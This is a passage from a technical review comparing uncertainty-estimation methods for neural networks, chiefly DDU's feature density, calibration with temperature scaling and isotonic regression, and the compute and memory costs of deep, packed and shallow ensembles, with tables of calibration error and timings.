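| Network and dataset | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Density and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 |
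| ViT-B transformer, ImageNet | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

Adding density nearly halved the remaining error for the VGG-16 but barely changed it for Xception. For the ResNet-18, ordinary temperature scaling removed 14.3 points of calibration error, and adding density removed only another 0.5. The transformer was the best calibrated model before any correction, though combining density with a more flexible form of temperature scaling lowered its error to 3.34. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, adding density to one of the other calibration methods raised the error from 11.0 to 15.0, although Tomani and colleagues describe the improvement from density as consistent.

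### Density-aware calibration for 3D object detection

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. These detectors represent each possible object by a feature vector called a query. The paper fitted one normalizing flow per class to the queries of correctly detected training objects, so the density refers to a single object instead of a whole scene. One version of the method multiplies the temperature by 1 + γ tanh(s·d), where d is the query's standardized log density, s is a learned sensitivity, and γ limits the correction so that an extreme density cannot override the detector's own confidence.

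The version that did best with the camera-based detector builds on isotonic regression, which converts scores into probabilities with a rising step function. It fits the steps to a weighted sum of confidence and density. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, measured on detections instead of classified images. The corrupted data cover ten kinds of sensor corruption at three severities. In the last row, training and calibration used scenes from Boston and testing used scenes from Singapore.

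| Test | No calibration | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector, corrupted data | 13.04 | 7.45 | 7.21 |
| Laser-scanner detector, corrupted data | 22.49 | 7.08 | 6.90 |
| Camera detector, Boston to Singapore | 10.11 | 5.14 | 3.65 |

On corrupted data, ordinary calibration again accounted for most of the improvement, and density reduced the remaining error by only about 3%. After the move to Singapore, the reduction was a more encouraging 29%. Density also improved the uncertainty estimates for objects' positions. For the laser-scanner detector on corrupted data, their miscalibration fell from 5.26% to 4.04%.

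The improvement in the camera detector's confidence scores on corrupted data depended on using flows, the more flexible density model. When Beemelmanns and colleagues replaced the flows with a Gaussian mixture, the kind of model DDU uses, the detector's calibration error was 7.43%, almost the same as without any density. The position uncertainty estimates still improved with the mixture. For the laser-scanner detector, the miscalibration was 4.09% with the mixture and 4.04% with flows. All three groups focused on calibration and novelty detection, so their results don't show how much a combined score would improve the ranking of errors, the task on which DDU's density did worst.

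## Counting the compute at equal quality

DDU needs only one network, while an ensemble needs several, but saving compute is an advantage only on tasks where DDU works as well as the ensemble. The size of the saving depends on the hardware, the number of classes and the kind of ensemble.

### Training and running times

Postels and colleagues timed the methods using a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 images on a single V100 graphics processor. MC dropout used ten passes per image. The last two columns give each time as a multiple of the softmax network's.

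| Method | Training, ms per image | Inference, ms per image | Training, relative | Inference, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| MC dropout | 1.13 | 5.17 | 1.0 | 14.4 |

The DDU figures may contain a copying error. The original table lists the same two times for DDU and DUE, the method with a Gaussian-process output layer, and attributes DUE to DDU's developers.

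The study did not time an ensemble, so its compute has to be estimated. Five softmax networks run in sequence would need about 5.7 ms per image to train and 1.8 ms for inference. By this estimate, the ensemble needs about 2.5 times as much compute as DDU for training and 3.7 times as much for inference. Training two ordinary networks would take about as long as training one DDU network. These ratios compare total computation, and a developer with five processors could shorten the wait by running all five members at once.

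Spectral normalization probably causes most of DDU's extra training time. DDU, SNGP and DUE all use it, and all took at least 2.26 ms, while MIR fits Gaussians without it and took 1.34 ms. In theory it should add little time. Postels and colleagues compare the extra work to passing one more image through the layers at each training step, which in their tests already processed 128 images. A more efficient implementation might therefore remove much of the overhead. Leaving spectral normalization out would bring the saving in training close to fivefold, and in the original tests doing so lowered a Wide-ResNet's novelty AUROC on house numbers by less than two points.

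Tuning DDU can use up the computation it saves in training. On handwritten digits, Postels and colleagues tried eleven strengths of spectral normalization for DDU. The same search on CIFAR-10 would take more than four times the computation of training five ordinary networks. Ensembles don't have this setting, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists as an advantage that they need no more tuning than a single network. Developers can avoid the search by using a published bound for DDU.

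Bui and Liu measured a smaller saving in inference time. On an RTX A5000 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, their four-network ensemble took 1.6 times as long per image as DDU. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ensemble took 1.2 times as long as SNGP, but they did not time DDU there. Their absolute times, about half a second per image for the Wide-ResNet, look too long to be right, so only the ratios are useful. Their method, Density-Softmax, took less than 1% longer than a plain network, which suggests that computing a density need not add much time.

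### Memory and arithmetic with many classes

With C classes and d features, DDU's covariance matrices contain C · d² numbers. The table compares this with the networks' weight counts from *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022). All figures are in millions.

| Dataset and network | Features | DDU's covariances | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
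| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 640 | 4.1 | 36.5 | 182 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 640 | 41 | 36.6 | 183 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 42 | 23.5 | 118 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 4,194 | 25.6 | 128 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DDU needs less memory than the ensemble. On ImageNet, its covariance matrices contain 4.2 billion numbers, which take up about 17 GB at the usual four bytes each, more than the 16 GB version of the V100 can hold. Because the matrices are symmetric, only half of each needs to be stored, but this still takes 16 times as much memory as five ResNet-50s.

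Published parameter counts can leave out the covariance matrices. Bui and Liu list 37.6 million parameters for DDU on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although DDU needs ten times as many covariance matrices for CIFAR-100, so the count must exclude them. SNGP does not have this problem. In the same comparison, it adds about a million parameters on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which matches the size of a single covariance matrix for 1,024 random features.

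The arithmetic grows in the same way. Computing the density of one image takes about C · d² multiplications, or 4.2 billion on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 needs 4.09 billion multiply-adds to process the image, so the density roughly doubles the work. Five networks then need about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as DDU, or 3.3 times as much if DDU's code exploits the symmetry. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the density adds only about 3% to the arithmetic. Most of the 36% extra time that Postels and colleagues measured is therefore probably software overhead, and their timings cannot simply be scaled up to ImageNet.

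Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes, as Mahalanobis scoring does, cuts the ImageNet storage to 4.2 million numbers. This is attractive for large pretrained models because fitting the matrix takes one pass through the training images and no further training of the network. But the resulting method is no longer DDU, so its quality has to be tested separately.

### The saving on each task

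DDU may save compute at equal quality when new classes are very different from the training classes. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, it detected house numbers about as well as a five-network ensemble, and it needs roughly a quarter of the ensemble's inference time. DDU is also promising for active learning, where it needed almost as few labelled digits as an ensemble. The model is retrained as labels arrive, so any saving in training recurs each time.

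DDU also roughly matched the ensemble on similar new classes, but even the ensemble gained little over softmax entropy there, despite using five times the computation. DDU gained less and doubled the training time, so whether it is worth using there is less clear than its comparison with the ensemble suggests.

Under gradual shift, softmax entropy ranked errors better than DDU's density and took less compute. SNGP also ranked errors better than DDU, and it took about 9% longer to train and 10% less time to run. On CIFAR-10-C, SNGP's error AUROC was within two points of a ten-network ensemble's, with about an eighth of the estimated inference time. This is the strongest evidence for a deterministic method on this task, though SNGP did no better than softmax entropy in the simulated driving scenes.

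MC dropout suits a team that can train only one model but can accept slower inference. It trained as quickly as the softmax network, and its error AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 0.866, slightly higher than the ensemble's. Its ten passes took more than ten times as long as DDU's single pass.

### Cheaper ensembles

The comparison so far assumes five separate networks, but several methods imitate an ensemble for less.

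A shallow ensemble shares one feature extractor and trains several output layers. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each output layer needs about 2 million multiply-adds, or 0.05% of the network's total, so even ten of them need far less compute than DDU's density calculation. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, a shallow ensemble detected corrupted ImageNet photographs better than DDU did. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless rate full ensembles as the gold standard, because separately trained networks can reach distinctly different solutions. They also place DDU in the top tier for novelty detection with little compute, but these are qualitative ratings, not timings.

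BatchEnsemble gives each member a small adjustment to one shared set of weights. This saves memory but not time, since every member still needs its own pass. MIMO trains one network to process several inputs together and produce a prediction for each. At test time, the inputs are copies of the same image. MIMO runs almost as fast as an ordinary network. But in tests by Laurent and colleagues, a MIMO ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers slightly less well than an ordinary one.

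Laurent and colleagues' method, Packed-Ensembles, divides the filters of each layer into groups, so that several narrow networks run in one pass. If each of M subnetworks has α/M times the original width, together they have α²/M times the original number of weights in each layer. Four subnetworks at half width (α = 2) therefore have as many weights as the original network, and dividing the filters within each subnetwork into further groups reduces that number.

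The table compares versions of ResNet-50, and both ensembles have four members. Accuracy and novelty AUROC are for CIFAR-10, and the AUROC uses house numbers as the foreign images. The times are relative to a single network and come from CIFAR-100 runs on an RTX 3090 with 16-bit numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, % | Novelty AUROC × 100 | Multiply-adds, billions | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
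| Single network | 95.1 | 91.9 | 1.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 95.9 | 95.2 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0 | 94.7 | 5.19 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Packed-Ensembles matched the deep ensemble in quality at less than half its inference time. The relative times for Packed-Ensembles are not far above DDU's 2.0 and 1.4. The two sets of timings come from different processors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests DDU has only a small compute advantage over an efficient ensemble.

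Operation counts would have been a poor measure of speed here. The packed network needs fewer multiply-adds than the single one but takes 1.7 times as long, because current software handles grouped filters inefficiently. With 32-bit numbers, it even trained more slowly than the deep ensemble. All these timings used processors released between 2017 and 2021, and newer hardware or software could change the ratios.

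Packing can reduce accuracy. A ResNet-18 was too small to divide for CIFAR-100, where the packed version was 1.8 points less accurate than the full ensemble. On ImageNet, a packed ResNet-50 needed 57% of the ensemble's multiply-adds and was 1.3 points less accurate. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Laurent and colleagues report that Packed-Ensembles had the highest accuracy and lowest calibration error, but they did not measure how well the method ranks errors.

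### One larger network instead of several

An ensemble may not be the right standard. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can provide the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, all trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on the newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one.

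In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the members signals shift beyond what their average uncertainty does. The members disagreed more on shifted images, but their disagreement was almost the same on familiar and shifted images for which they were, on average, equally uncertain. Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with 137 single models on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. The ensembles did only as well on shifted data as would be expected of single models that did equally well on familiar data.

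The main practical objection to the larger network is that it may need more compute than the ensemble. Laurent and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width on ImageNet. It was one point more accurate than an ensemble of four ordinary ResNet-50s, but it needed 70.0 billion multiply-adds per image, against 16.4 billion for the four together. Abe and colleagues concede that a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy to train, and that the choice may depend on the computing budget. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters did not improve a network under medium to strong shift.

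The wide ResNet-50 was also much worse calibrated on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes. Its calibration error was 0.172, and the ensemble's was 0.018. On ordinary photographs the order was reversed, with an error of 0.022 for the wide ResNet-50 and 0.233 for the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy on those photographs was 79.2%, so overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 0.208, and the ensemble must have been underconfident on at least some of them. An underconfident model can become well calibrated by accident when its accuracy falls, so the ImageNet-R result is weaker evidence for ensembles than it looks.

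Abe and colleagues studied shifts that leave the classes unchanged, so their argument does not affect the case for using DDU to detect distant new classes. It matters more for errors under shift. If an ensemble helps there mostly because it is a better classifier, a density fitted to the features of an unchanged classifier cannot reproduce that benefit, and the computation DDU uses for spectral normalization might do more good in a somewhat larger network.
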